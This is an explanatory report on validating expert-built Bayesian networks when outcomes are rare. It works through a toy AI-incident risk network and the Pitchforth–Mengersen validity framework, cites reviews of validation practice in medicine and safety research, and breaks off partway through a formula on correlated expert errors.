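# Validating expert-built Bayesian networks when outcome data are scarce

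## What is an expert-built Bayesian network, and why can outcomes rarely test it?

A Bayesian network models an uncertain situation with a diagram, in which arrows join the quantities that affect one another, and a set of tables that give the strength of each effect as probabilities. Doctors, engineers, lawyers and ecologists use such networks. *BARD* (2020), by Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, describes a software platform on which groups of analysts build networks together. It traces the networks back to Sewall Wright's diagrams of causal paths in the 1920s and 1930s, and the modern theory to a 1988 book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

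With enough records, a computer can learn both the diagram and the tables from data. Often the records don't exist, because the event is new or almost never happens, so experts supply the model from their own judgment. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) reports that in one review of published networks for environmental risk assessment, 18 of the 69 that stated their sources relied on expert judgment with no learning from data, and another 41 combined the two. People normally trust a forecasting model when its forecasts match what happens, but the shortage of data that led them to consult experts also leaves few outcomes to compare the forecasts against.

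### Nodes, arrows and tables

Each uncertain quantity in the network is a node with a short list of possible states, such as "yes" and "no". An arrow from one node, called the parent, to another means that the parent's state directly affects the probabilities of the other node's states. The arrows cannot form a loop. Every node has a conditional probability table, which gives the probabilities of its states for each combination of its parents' states. The table for a node without parents has only one row.

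The example network below has five nodes, each with the states yes and no. It describes one system-year, meaning one AI system operating for a year. The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.

| Node | Meaning of "yes" | Parents | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | The system has a dangerous capability | none | 0.3 |
| S | The safeguards hold | none | 0.8 |
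| R | The response to an incident, if one is needed, succeeds | none | 0.9 |
| I | A serious incident occurs | C and S | 0.20 if C yes, S no; 0.02 if both yes; 0.01 if both no; 0.001 if C no, S yes |
| H | A catastrophe occurs | I and R | 0.10 if I yes, R no; 0.01 if both yes; 0 if I no |

The missing arrows matter as much as the ones on the page. Nothing runs from C straight to H, so a dangerous capability bears on catastrophe only by way of a serious incident. Once someone knows whether an incident occurred and whether the response succeeded, learning C changes nothing about the probability of H. The general rule is that each node, given its parents, is independent of every node that does not lie downstream of it. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) uses this rule as the formal definition of a Bayesian network and gives an equivalent one: the joint distribution,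 meaning the probability of every complete combination of states, factorises into one term for each node. For the example network the factorisation is

P(C, S, R, I, H) = P(C) × P(S) × P(R) × P(I | C, S) × P(H | I, R)

where the vertical bar means "given". Take a year in which the capability is present, the safeguards fail, an incident follows, the response fails and a catastrophe results. Its probability is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.00012. Eleven table entries fix the probability of all 32 combinations, where a direct list would need 31.

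To find the probability of a serious incident from any cause, add up the four combinations of C and S:

| C | S | Probability of the combination | Probability of an incident | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.01200 |
| yes | yes | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.00480 |
| no | no | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.00140 |
| no | yes | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.001 | 0.00056 |

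The last column sums to P(I) = 0.01876, or about one incident in 53 system-years. Almost two thirds of this probability comes from the first row, a combination that occurs in only 6% of years.

The network is built to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe, H. The response to an incident fails with probability 0.1. A catastrophe follows with probability 0.10 if the response fails and 0.01 if it succeeds, so an incident leads to a catastrophe with probability 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019. Without an incident, the probability of a catastrophe is zero. Since an incident has probability 0.01876, P(H) = 0.01876 × 0.019 = 0.000356, or roughly one catastrophe in 2,800 system-years.

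Users can also enter an observation and reason backwards. If a serious incident has happened, the two rows with C present account for 0.0168 of its total probability of 0.01876, so the probability of a dangerous capability rises from 0.3 to 0.90. Nicholson and colleagues give a longer example about drug testing at the Olympics. Their network starts with a 2.33% chance that a competitor has cheated. A positive first sample from a swimmer raises it to 32.41%, and a positive second sample raises it to 95.79%. Learning that she was taking a medicine that can trigger the test lowers it to 49.24%. People are bad at these calculations, and the software does them without error. If the arrows and tables are right, every number computed from them is right too, so whether to trust the network depends on what the experts put in.

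### How experts supply the parts

Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, divide the work into two stages. The first is a conversation in ordinary language about which variables to include, what states each can take and where the arrows go. Experts without statistical training don't naturally see the independence claims in a diagram, so *Customised Structural Elicitation* (2018) recommends that the modeller turn each claim into a plain question about relevance. For the example network, the modeller could ask, "If you already knew whether an incident had occurred and whether the response had worked, would knowing about the capability help you predict a catastrophe?" An expert who answers yes disagrees with the diagram, which assumes that it would not help.

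The second stage fills in the tables, and it is the heavier burden. A table needs

(s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ) × (s_c − 1)

separate numbers, where s₁ to sₙ are the numbers of states of the n parents and s_c is that of the child. For node I this comes to 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. With eight two-state parents it would be 256, and with eight three-state parents 6,561. Each entry asks an expert to picture a particular combination of circumstances, possibly one that nobody has ever seen, and put a probability on it. Tired experts become more prone to bias.

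Several interview protocols exist to limit the damage. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and receive feedback on the group's answers between rounds. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a facilitator leads a discussion before anyone gives a number, then steers the group towards consensus. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts give private estimates, hold a discussion and revise their estimates in private, and the results are combined mathematically. Drury and colleagues point out that none of these protocols reduces the number of questions.

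Modellers therefore often assume that each parent acts on the child separately. The best-known version, the noisy-OR, needs roughly one number per parent, so the count grows in step with the parents instead of doubling with each new one. Drury and colleagues consider this assumption usually too strong. In the example network, suppose the experts give only three of the four numbers for I: 0.001 when nothing is wrong, 0.02 when only the capability is present and 0.01 when only the safeguards fail. A noisy-OR with an allowance for background causes gives the fourth, for when both hold, as 1 − (0.98 × 0.99 ÷ 0.999) = 0.029, where the full table has 0.20. P(H) falls to 0.00016, less than half its former value, although the three numbers the experts gave are unchanged.

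In practice, the process is often less formal than any of these protocols. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes a network built with three specialists in emergency medicine, each with more than a decade in the field. Engineers interviewed them, converted their remarks into draft probabilities, and asked the same specialists to challenge the draft. One remark was that a leg amputation "almost always" causes severe bleeding. That could mean a probability of 0.9 or 0.99, and the engineers chose the number for the first draft.

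### Verification, validation and reliability

Verification is checking that the modellers built what they meant to build. If someone types 0.002 instead of 0.02 into the table for I, P(H) drops from 0.000356 to 0.000274, and comparing the table with the interview notes will reveal the error. This comparison will not detect a mistake by the expert, such as saying 0.02 when the true value is 0.2.

Validation means gathering evidence that a model describes its system well enough for a stated use. Sargent (2015) writes in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* that a model can be valid for one question and invalid for another, and that its developers should decide how accurate it must be before they start building it, or soon after. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) reports a similar view among philosophers,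 that detailed numerical predictions may call for stricter standards than conclusions about how a class of systems behaves. The example network might be good enough to show that safeguards matter most where there is a dangerous capability, but useless for certifying that the yearly risk is below one in 2,000.

In *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013) define a valid model as one that gives a good output and also describes the mechanism that produces it. If the table for H in the example were changed so that a catastrophe followed 19% of incidents with a failed response and none with a successful one, P(H) would still be exactly 0.000356. But a perfect response would then remove the whole risk, instead of only 47% of it as in the original network. No count of catastrophes, however long, could show which network was right, even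 though a government deciding what to spend on emergency response would want to know.

Reliability is the degree to which different teams, or one team on different occasions, reach the same result. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) treat it as a precondition of accuracy in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, a critical review of quantitative risk assessment (estimating the probability and size of harm with a numerical model). They cite benchmark exercises in which several teams used the same source data to estimate the likelihood of the same accident, civilian deaths from a gas release. The answers commonly differed by more than a factor of a thousand, and in the extreme by a million. A thousandfold range around the example network's figure would run from one catastrophe in 2,800 system-years to one in 2.8 million. The teams chose their own methods, which accounts for some of the spread,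 and the exercises did not test Bayesian networks specifically.

Poor reliability, such as this disagreement, can refute a claim to accuracy. Agreement would not have established accuracy, because two teams that interview the same experts may both arrive at 0.000356 and both be wrong.

### The evidence in an event-free record

Suppose that 100 independent system-years pass without a catastrophe. The probability of this record is (1 − 0.000356)^100 = 0.965 under the example network, and 0.70 under a rival network with a risk ten times higher, at 0.00356 per system-year. The record is therefore only 0.965 ÷ 0.70 = 1.38 times as probable under the example network as under the rival. Someone who initially gave each network a 50% chance of being right should now give the example network 58% and the rival 42%.

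A network with a tenth of the original risk would fit the record slightly better, by a factor of 1.03. Even with a yearly risk of just under 3%, more than 80 times the network's figure, one century in twenty would pass without a catastrophe. Favouring the example network over its riskier rival by 20 to 1 would take about 930 independent system-years with no catastrophe. Copies of one AI model share faults, so running 100 of them for a year may amount to far fewer than 100 independent trials.

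A single catastrophe in the 100 system-years would be more informative, favouring the riskier network by about 7 to 1, but nobody can rely on catastrophes as a method of testing. Rae and colleagues describe the same problem in industrial safety, where a plant's forty years without an accident are negligible evidence that an assessment predicting one accident in a million years was correct. A plant with a thousand times the predicted risk would still have a 0.96 probability of going forty years without an accident.

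Rain forecasts don't have this problem because a result comes in every day. Suppose one forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain each day, another gives 40%, and it rains on 30% of days. If the days are independent, the likelihood ratio in favour of the first forecaster is nearly 9 after 100 days and more than 2,600 after a year. Although the two forecasters disagree far less than the two networks do, a season of results is enough to start to tell them apart.

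Rae and colleagues found few direct comparisons of risk estimates with outcomes, and all of them concern frequent events, typically failures of sub-systems inside a larger assessment. Estimates for precursors could be tested in a similar way, such as the example network's estimate of about two serious incidents per 100 system-years. For the rare event itself, Aven, Andersen and colleagues (2015) recall the view of the field's early writers that some questions are "trans-scientific", meaning that they can be put to science but science cannot answer them. Their discussion paper from a specialist group in the Society for Risk Analysis, *Risk Analysis Foundations*, gives predicting rare events under very large uncertainty as an example. They still see value in risk assessment because it can also describe what people know and do not know, though it then needs to be judged by other criteria.

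### The four parts open to testing

Those other criteria can draw on much more of a network than its final number. Mahoney and Laskey (1996), in *Network Engineering for Complex Belief Networks*, built models of military units with about 50 variables each. They had experts review the definitions, states, independence assumptions and probabilities, and then the model's conclusions on a set of test scenarios. They note that conclusions can be compared with the truth only where there are outcome data. Pitchforth and Mengersen divide a network in a similar but more systematic way, into structure, discretisation, parameters and behaviour.

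A network's structure is its nodes and arrows. The example network has no arrow from C to R, so it assumes that incidents with dangerous systems are as easy to contain as any others. Suppose instead that the response succeeds 70% of the time when the capability is present and 98.6% of the time when it is absent. The overall success rate is still 0.9, so an expert who looked only at that number would see nothing wrong, but P(H) rises by 80%, to 0.00064.

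Discretisation is the choice of states for each node. If S can only be yes or no, the network cannot represent safeguards that stop most attacks but miss a few, and two experts who both answer 0.8 may be using different thresholds for "hold". The parameters are the probabilities in the tables, and some of them describe events common enough that records exist somewhere, even if there are none for H.

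A network's behaviour is its output, P(H), and how that output changes when someone changes an input. Because behaviour depends on the other three parts, Pitchforth and Mengersen recommend testing those parts first. Testing behaviour alone can also miss errors, since two mistakes in the tables can cancel out and leave a plausible P(H). For their tests, Pitchforth and Mengersen adapt seven kinds of validity from psychometrics, which measures things that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence. They treat validity as something that evidence gradually strengthens, rather than a clean pass or fail, and warn that some tests already used for Bayesian networks can show only that a model is reliable.

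## Which tests does the best-known validation framework propose?

The framework grew out of Pitchforth and Mengersen's work on a Bayesian network of the time that arriving passengers spend in processing at Australian airports. They built the network with managers and operational staff of the Australian Customs and Border Protection Service, which wanted more informative reports on its performance. Because airports are critical infrastructure, both the experts and the modellers needed to have confidence in the result. But the network was based on expert judgment, and they had no complete dataset to test it on.

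Pitchforth and Mengersen propose 24 questions, grouped under seven kinds of validity. Most of the questions concern one part of the network at a time, which makes it easier to locate a fault. When outcome data are scarce, modellers usually ask the experts who built the network whether they agree with it. Pitchforth and Mengersen consider this necessary but not sufficient.

### The true model behind the tests

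Pitchforth and Mengersen assume that every phenomenon has a "true" model, or a set of acceptable true models, that nobody can observe. Validation then means collecting evidence that the experts' network resembles such a model. This assumption, like the seven kinds of validity, comes from psychometrics.

The framework allows for a set of true models, which matters because two different diagrams can be equally right. If we remove node I (a serious incident) from the example network and draw arrows from C, S and R straight to H, the table for H needs eight entries. For a year in which the capability is present, the safeguards fail and the response would fail too, the entry is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. If we calculate the other seven in the same way, the four-node network gives exactly the same probability of catastrophe as the five-node one for every combination of C, S and R. Forecasting incidents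 requires the five-node network, but the two are equally right for forecasting catastrophes from those three inputs. A test that counts nodes and arrows would still show a difference between them.

### The questions and their order

The table condenses the questions to one per cell. A dash means that the paper poses no separate question there.

| Validity | Structure | Discretisation | Parameters | Behaviour or whole model |
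|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomological | – | – | – | Does the model fit within an established literature? |
| Face | Do the nodes and arrows look as experts or the literature would predict? | Do the states reflect what experts know? | Are the probabilities close to what experts would expect? | – |
| Content | Does the model have all the relevant factors and relations, and no others? | Does each node have all the states it can take, and no others? | Do the tables reflect all the possibilities known to experts and the literature? | – |
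| Concurrent | Does part of the network act like the matching part of a related network? | Do the matching parts use the same states? | Do the matching parts have the same probabilities? | – |
| Convergent | How similar are the nodes and arrows to those in models of nearby subjects? | How similar are the states? | Do corresponding nodes have similar probabilities? | – |
| Discriminant | How different are the nodes and arrows from those in models of distant subjects? | How different are the states? | Do nodes with opposite meanings have different probabilities? | Can experts pick the right model out of several plausible ones? |
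| Predictive | – | – | – | Does the network behave as the real system would? |

Nomological validity comes first because several later tests depend on it. The airport network should fit within research on terminals, way-finding and security, and on modelling complex systems. While checking this, the modeller maps which subjects are closely related to the network and which are distant, and later uses the map to choose models for comparison. A network that fits no literature may still be valid, but its builders have to argue for it. Pitchforth and Mengersen expect such networks to be very unusual outside fields such as advanced physics, where new findings can overturn the whole discipline.

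To test face validity, someone might check that the airport network includes baggage delivery time and relates it, at about the right strength, to the time passengers spend picking up their bags. Pitchforth and Mengersen call this the weakest kind of validity. Because experts rarely disagree with their own judgment, the two recommend asking people who did not help build the network. Content validity involves a more systematic search for gaps, such as checking whether the network includes all the factors that regulators consider important. Content validity is low if the network divides a quantity into two levels when the literature usually uses three. A node with the states "above twelve people" and "below twelve people" has a more basic fault, since it has no state for exactly twelve.

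The next three kinds of validity all involve other models. The airport network shares some nodes with a model of customer satisfaction at the same airport, and concurrent validity requires the shared parts to match, including the direction of the arrows. For convergent validity, the airport network should resemble a network for cargo passing through a seaport, and for discriminant validity, it should differ from a model of students progressing through school. Discriminant validity also includes a version of the Turing test, in which experts try to pick out the network exactly as elicited from among many variants. For the example network, the variants might give 0.05, 0.20 and 0.50 as the probability of an incident when the capability is present and the safeguards fail. If a fresh panel chose 0.20, the elicited value, that would count in the network's favour, though this test seems closer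 to face validity, since it again measures whether the model matches what experts believe.

Predictive validity comes last because testing it requires running the network. The usual test compares the network's forecasts with outcomes. When there are no outcome data, Pitchforth and Mengersen allow a comparison with a hypothesis about how the system behaves, which the modeller might derive from case studies or formal walkthroughs. Some hypotheses are nearly certain, such as that an airport with no arriving passengers will process none. Others are expert opinion, and a match with them is a weaker result than the word "predictive" suggests, because it shows only that the network's output agrees with what somebody expected, and that person may have been mistaken.

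The order also saves work. If experts add the missing arrow from C to R in the example network, the single figure of 0.9 for a successful response must be replaced by two figures. A modeller who had already spent a week confirming the 0.9 would have to start again.

### The two fields behind the framework

Pitchforth and Mengersen trace the kinds of validity to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, which identified four kinds, and to later work that reclassified and extended them. The list of seven follows William Trochim's 2001 guide to research methods.

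Many of the specific tests come from system dynamics, a method of simulating systems as quantities that build up, drain away and feed back on one another. Pitchforth and Mengersen take eight tests from Yaman Barlas's 1996 review of validation in that field. They treat "parameter confirmation", for example, as concurrent validity applied to the network's probabilities. Four of the eight concern the model's behaviour and so belong to predictive validity. These include the extreme-conditions test, which they credit to a 1980 paper by Jay Forrester and Peter Senge on building confidence in system dynamics models.

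Some tests changed when they were adapted to Bayesian networks. In a model made of equations, dimensional consistency means that the units on both sides agree. A table of probabilities has no units, so Pitchforth and Mengersen redefine the test as checking that a node's states cover every possibility, as in the example of the twelve people. The behaviour tests also have fewer features to compare with the real world. A system dynamics model produces curves over time, and an analyst can check whether they rise, level off or oscillate as the real quantities do. The example network covers a single system-year and contains no feedback, so the analyst can check only its probabilities and how they shift when an input changes.

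### What carries over from psychometrics

A psychologist can check whether an intelligence test works by giving it to several hundred people and comparing their scores with their school grades. If high scores tend to go with high grades, that is evidence for the test, because both sets of numbers come from real people and might easily have been unrelated. Nobody can calculate such a correlation between one airport network and one seaport network, because each describes a single system. The modeller instead compares the two diagrams and judges how alike they are. The resemblance may reflect something about airports and seaports, or only that both teams learned modelling from the same textbook.

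The outputs of two networks run on the same inputs can be correlated, but the correlation doesn't show whether their probabilities are similar in size. The example network gives a probability of catastrophe for each of the eight combinations of C, S and R. If a second network gave one tenth of each probability, the correlation would be 1, even though one network forecasts a catastrophe every 2,800 system-years and the other every 28,000. This doesn't matter for intelligence scores, because their units are arbitrary and only people's relative positions matter. But a risk model is often needed to estimate how large the probability is.

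Pitchforth and Mengersen acknowledge that judging a complex model is very different from judging a score for a single trait, which is why they also draw on other fields. They see the closest parallel in the network's parameters. Each probability can serve as a score for a belief, so research on how groups of people give such scores becomes useful. The parallel is also closer for networks applied to many cases. For example, the conclusions of a network for interpreting athletes' drug tests can be compared with other evidence about the same athletes, whereas a network for one rare event in one kind of system has no such population to study.

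Concurrent and convergent validity are hard to distinguish when they are applied to Bayesian networks instead of psychometric measures. In the paper's summary of psychometrics, both compare a measure with a theoretically related one in the same sample, and concurrent validity adds that the two should vary at the same point in time. This difference disappears for a network with fixed probabilities, which has no scores that vary from day to day. Pitchforth and Mengersen instead use concurrent validity for a part that two networks share and convergent validity for the similarity between models of similar systems. Their questions for the two are still almost the same, and a modeller could easily count one comparison model twice.

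The distinction is worth keeping if the two comparisons supply different evidence. Suppose another team has fitted a small network of C, S and I to incident records for the same AI systems, and also finds a probability of 0.02 for an incident when the capability is present and the safeguards hold. This match connects one entry in the example network to observed events, though it doesn't test the table for H. A resemblance to an expert-built model of explosions at chemical plants, with hazards, barriers and emergency crews in place of C, S and R, would be much weaker evidence, because it would show only that two groups of experts think about accidents in similar ways. Pitchforth and Mengersen write that the comparison network for concurrent validity should "preferably" be driven by data, and without that condition there is little reason to count concurrent validity separately.

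Discriminant validity has a different weakness, which is that almost any network can pass. Even a badly mistaken version of the example network would look nothing like a model of students moving through school. The test is harder to pass in psychometrics, where an intelligence test can turn out to measure something else, such as reading speed, and a correlation will reveal this. Pitchforth and Mengersen partly address the problem by recommending a contrasting model from a subject very close to the one used for convergent validity. For the airport, this could be a network of departing passengers, which should include the same terminal but no baggage reclaim.

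### Adding up the results

Pitchforth and Mengersen describe validity as a question of "additive strength" and recommend weighing the evidence from all the tests together. But they set no pass mark, give no weights, and leave formalising and quantifying many of the tests to future work.

Many of the questions begin with "how similar" or "how different" but set no threshold, so the builders can decide after seeing the answer that it was similar enough. There is a good case against a single pass mark, since a network can be adequate for one use and not for another. A team could instead write down beforehand which results would make it change the network.

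Evidence from several tests also adds up only when the tests can fail for different reasons. Suppose a network's structure has a 50% chance of being adequate, and each test passes 90% of adequate structures and 30% of faulty ones. An adequate structure is three times as likely to pass as a faulty one, so one pass raises the probability of adequacy from 50% to 75%. If the tests err independently, each further pass triples the odds.

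Now suppose that a quarter of faulty structures contain a mistake that is common throughout the field. The missing arrow from C to R could be one. If everyone who writes about incident response assumes that it works equally well for all systems, a second panel of experts will approve the diagram, the literature will contain no such arrow, and published models will lack it too. Let these structures pass each test 90% of the time, just as adequate ones do, and let the other faulty structures pass only 10% of the time. The average pass rate for faulty structures is still 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, so each test on its own is exactly as good as before. The combined results are very different:

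| Tests passed, with no failures | Probability of an adequate structure if errors are independent | Probability if a quarter of faulty structures have the common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | 79% |
| 3 | 96% | 80% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 80% |

In the last column, the second test adds a little and the next eight add almost nothing, because by then the tests have ruled out nearly every fault except the common one, which they cannot detect. Passing one more test that is as good as the first but does not depend on the field's shared beliefs would raise the 80% to 92%. For the missing arrow, such a test might use records of whether responses failed more often when the system involved had a dangerous capability.

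The numbers are invented, but this kind of overlap can easily occur when using the framework. Reviewers can rely on the same experts and literature to assess both face and content validity. The map drawn up for nomological validity later guides the choice of comparison models, so if it omits a relevant field, the tests that rely on it may all miss knowledge from that field. It would be sensible to group the results by the source of their information and to treat five passes from one source as little more evidence than one pass.

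A failure deserves more weight than a pass. With the rates above, 10% of adequate structures and 70% of faulty ones fail a given test, so a single failure lowers the probability that a structure is adequate from 50% to 12.5%. A simple count of passes may therefore overrate a network with six passes and one failure, especially if the six passes share a source and the failure comes from a different one.

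### How often modellers validate their networks

Pitchforth, Wu and Mengersen (2014) applied the framework to an airport terminal model in *Applying a validation framework to a working airport terminal model*. Two of the three had designed the framework with airports in mind, so the study could not show how well it works for other teams or subjects. The 2013 paper had noted that applying the tests to complex models elsewhere would be valuable.

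Reviews of published networks suggest that structured validation by experts is rare. *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling* (2025) reports that nearly 60% of the papers it assessed described how their network was verified and validated. About two thirds used statistical evaluation. Almost none used expert evaluation, and those that did failed to describe it adequately. Roughly 80% described some form of sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs or probabilities to see how much the output changes. This can show which numbers affect the output most, but not whether those numbers are correct.

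Software may be part of the reason. Pitchforth and Mengersen note that three widely used packages, GeNIe, Hugin and Netica, can all run versions of sensitivity analysis. Nicholson and colleagues observe that existing packages offer several ways to validate a network against data but do not support structured expert validation, such as the Pitchforth and Mengersen framework. For expert validation, users can only try "what if" scenarios as they think of them. The BARD platform has the same limitation, although its group discussions give analysts another chance to find each other's mistakes.

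In medicine, where records are more plentiful, *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues, 2020) covered 123 papers published between 2012 and 2018. Of these, 48% either omitted the steps for developing and validating the network or left readers to infer them. The reviewers judged 34% of the networks credible, meaning that they had a clear logic and appeared to describe what they were intended to describe, which is close to face validity. Two thirds of the credible networks drew on expert or published knowledge. Only 5% of the papers showed acceptable accuracy on data other than those used to build the network.

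Most of these medical networks took their probabilities from data, so the figures don't transfer directly to expert-built networks. The standards are also hard to transfer. Kyrimi and colleagues consider checks on particular cases or scenarios useful but insufficient. Their minimum is internal validation, in which modellers repeatedly hold back or resample part of their data to test predictions. A network for an event that has never happened cannot meet that minimum for its main output.

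Only 53% of the papers printed the complete diagram, and only seven of the 123 gave a full list of the probabilities. This affects the framework because its tests of concurrent and convergent validity need other networks to compare with, including their states and tables. If publication habits are similar in other fields, a modeller who wants to run these tests will often find that a suitable network exists but its probabilities are unavailable.

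Validation is also uncommon in safety research more broadly. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, note that several industries use quantitative risk analysis in design, licensing and operations, but academic research on its validity is much scarcer. *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis* (2021) covers 151 articles published in *Safety Science* between 2010 and 2019. It found no relationship between how often articles considered validation and the type of model, the industry or the country. A sample of that size, divided among many categories, could miss moderate differences, but it gives no sign that any branch of safety research has a solution others could adopt.

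Sadeghi, in *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries*, likewise concludes that validation is uncommon among researchers and that practitioners find it difficult because they lack clear guidance. The thesis offers 15 tests for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard-finding method that has become popular because it treats accidents as products of a whole system. To evaluate the tests, Sadeghi interviewed specialists in the method, who welcomed the guidance and found some of the additional tests interesting. Their approval is a reason to try the tests, but to learn whether the tests make an analysis more accurate, someone would have to plant known errors in several analyses and count how many the tests catch. The Pitchforth and Mengersen framework could be tested the same way.

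## What does the experts' approval show?

Face validity and content validity both rest on people's opinions, the first about whether the network looks right and the second about whether it is complete. Reviewers approve most networks, so the value of their approval depends on whether they would have noticed a mistake and objected to it.

### Approval from the builders

The experts who built a network are the easiest reviewers to find and usually the least informative. Pitchforth and Mengersen use the term "criterion contamination" for testing a model on the same people or data that went into building it. In the example network, an expert who left out the arrow from C (a dangerous capability) to R (a successful response) thought it was unnecessary, and will probably still think so a month later. If builders approve 98% of sound networks and 95% of faulty ones, their approval raises the probability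 that a network is sound from 50% to only 50.8%.

Some published validations go only a little further than this. *What is an expert?* (Caley, O'Leary and colleagues, 2013) describes a network that rates the expertise of taxonomists from factors such as the number and quality of their species descriptions. Three taxonomists helped design the diagram, and four others supplied the weights for its tables. When the four gave their weights, the team also showed them the structure as a test of five of the seven kinds of validity, and they raised no concerns. Because they had not drawn the diagram, their lack of objections is some evidence that the structure is valid, but weaker evidence than if they had deliberately searched for faults and found none. The team later showed the network to specialists in statistics and modelling from outside taxonomy, who could judge the method better than the subject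 matter.

Builders do find some errors when they review their own work. Mahoney and Laskey had several experts working on related models of military units, and their elicitation review exposed definitions and judgments that were inconsistent across models. They also gave the experts charts ranking each piece of evidence by how much it changed a conclusion. In the chart for how long a Scud missile battery would stay in one place, the battery's current activity ranked first, and wind and temperature ranked near the bottom. An expert who misses a wrong number in a large table can still notice if a chart ranks the weather above the battery's current activity. The experts found inconsistencies using these charts, and the team corrected the models.

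These corrections make a network represent its experts' beliefs more accurately. Mahoney and Laskey claimed no more than that, and wrote that it was not yet feasible to test whether the system met its operational need. Unusual cases are the ones that matter for a network about catastrophes, and Mahoney and Laskey also warned that experts may have difficulty judging a network's output in such cases.

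### Years of review in a cancer clinic

A network built at Leipzig for treating cancer of the larynx shows how much work expert review can take. Cypko (2016), in *Selected clinical applications I*, reports that one physician and one computer scientist developed it over three years, working daily in the first year, twice a week in the second and weekly in the third. The network grew to more than 1,100 items of information and 1,500 dependencies. Because only one physician took part, the project could not show whether another would have disagreed.

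Cypko (2017), in *Therapy Decision Support System using Bayesian Networks for Multidisciplinary Treatment Decisions*, describes a validation cycle that combined expert review with patient data. It covered only the part of the network that determines the stage of the tumour, which alone had 303 variables. When the team ran this part on 66 patient records, they traced the imprecise predictions to four causes: wrong data, missing data, errors in the model, and relevant observations being outweighed by others. An expert who reads the probability tables one at a time could easily miss the last of these, because each entry can look reasonable even when their combined effect is wrong.

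The team then corrected both the data and the model, so the same 66 records could no longer provide an independent test. Expert review has a similar limit. Cypko (2020), in *Model Validation*, warns that a complete expert review takes a long time and can cause overfitting, where repairs suit the reviewed cases but fail on new ones.

*A Treatment Decision Support Model for Laryngeal Cancer Based on Bayesian Networks* (Hikal, Gaebel and colleagues, 2023) describes a later, much smaller Leipzig model. The researchers cut their planned network to nine nodes after reviews with clinicians. They compared the network with the decisions of the hospital's tumour board, the meeting at which specialists choose each patient's treatment. For 92 patients and five possible treatments, the network matched the board on 419 of 460 decisions, or 91%.

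That figure measures agreement with experts, since the study did not measure whether patients did better on the treatments the network favoured. It is also less impressive than it looks, because surgery was the most common treatment, with 80 patients, compared with nine for combined chemotherapy and radiation and three for radiation alone. By these counts, recommending only surgery for every patient would have matched the board on at least 93% of the decisions.

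Two related cancer networks underwent expert review and then a comparison with past cases. In *Bayesian Networks to Support Decision-Making for Immune-Checkpoint Blockade*, physicians and computer scientists reviewed the model regularly before the team compared it with 25 tumour-board decisions. In *A Treatment Decision Model for Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma*, the specialists who evaluated the nodes, links and probabilities had also helped develop the model.

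### A separate panel

Modellers can get the outside reviewers that Pitchforth and Mengersen recommend by dividing the available experts into two groups, one to build the network and one to review it. *Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support* (2023) took a similar approach for a network that helps clinicians recognise dangerous causes of back pain. The team recruited 16 clinicians to build it. Eight finished the online stage in time and attended the first workshop, and seven attended the second. Five spinal specialists who had taken no part in building the network then reviewed it.

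The team also compared the network with published lists of signs and risk factors, and ran it on cases with known diagnoses. The table shows all three results for six conditions. In the third column, 1 means the outside panel and the builders agreed perfectly. The last column gives the probability that the network ranks a random case with the condition above a random case without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

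| Condition | Published factors linked to it in the network | Outside panel's agreement | Accuracy on cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauda equina syndrome (compressed nerves at the base of the spine) | 5 of 7 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Cancer or other growth | 4 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Inflammatory condition | 4 of 8 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Fracture | 2 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Infection | 7 of 9 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Nerve root condition | 1 of 7 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

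The panel was most useful on fractures. Unlike the published list, the builders' diagram linked fractures to bladder and bowel trouble and left out pain levels and a history of cancer. Workshop recordings showed that the builders had discussed the difference between fractures from injury and fractures from disease, but the final diagram did not include it. Reviewers who had missed those discussions could judge only the diagram, and they objected to it.

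The panel's approval was a poorer guide. The panel agreed with the builders more closely on infections and nerve root conditions than on cauda equina syndrome, yet the network did little better than guessing on the first two. The panel may still have been right about the infection links. Infections share their signs with many other conditions, so a network can have sensible links and still be unable to distinguish infections from those conditions.

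The accuracy figures are weakly supported. The tests used only 19 basic cases, plus variations on each, and these included two cases of inflammatory conditions and one of a nerve root condition. Sixteen of the 19 came from the same 2020 publication that supplied the factor lists for four of the conditions, so the first and last columns are not fully independent tests.

### What a second panel shares with the first

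Reviewers who did not build the network have no work of their own to defend, but they may have learned the subject from the same sources as the people who built it. In *Bayesian belief network modelling of household food security in rural South Africa*, the team checked its diagram with new experts from the same advisory group as the first set. If that group had a common blind spot, the new experts probably had it too. The same would be true of two panels on AI risk that had read the same incident reports and the same few influential papers.

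A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra reviewers. If n experts estimate a probability, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

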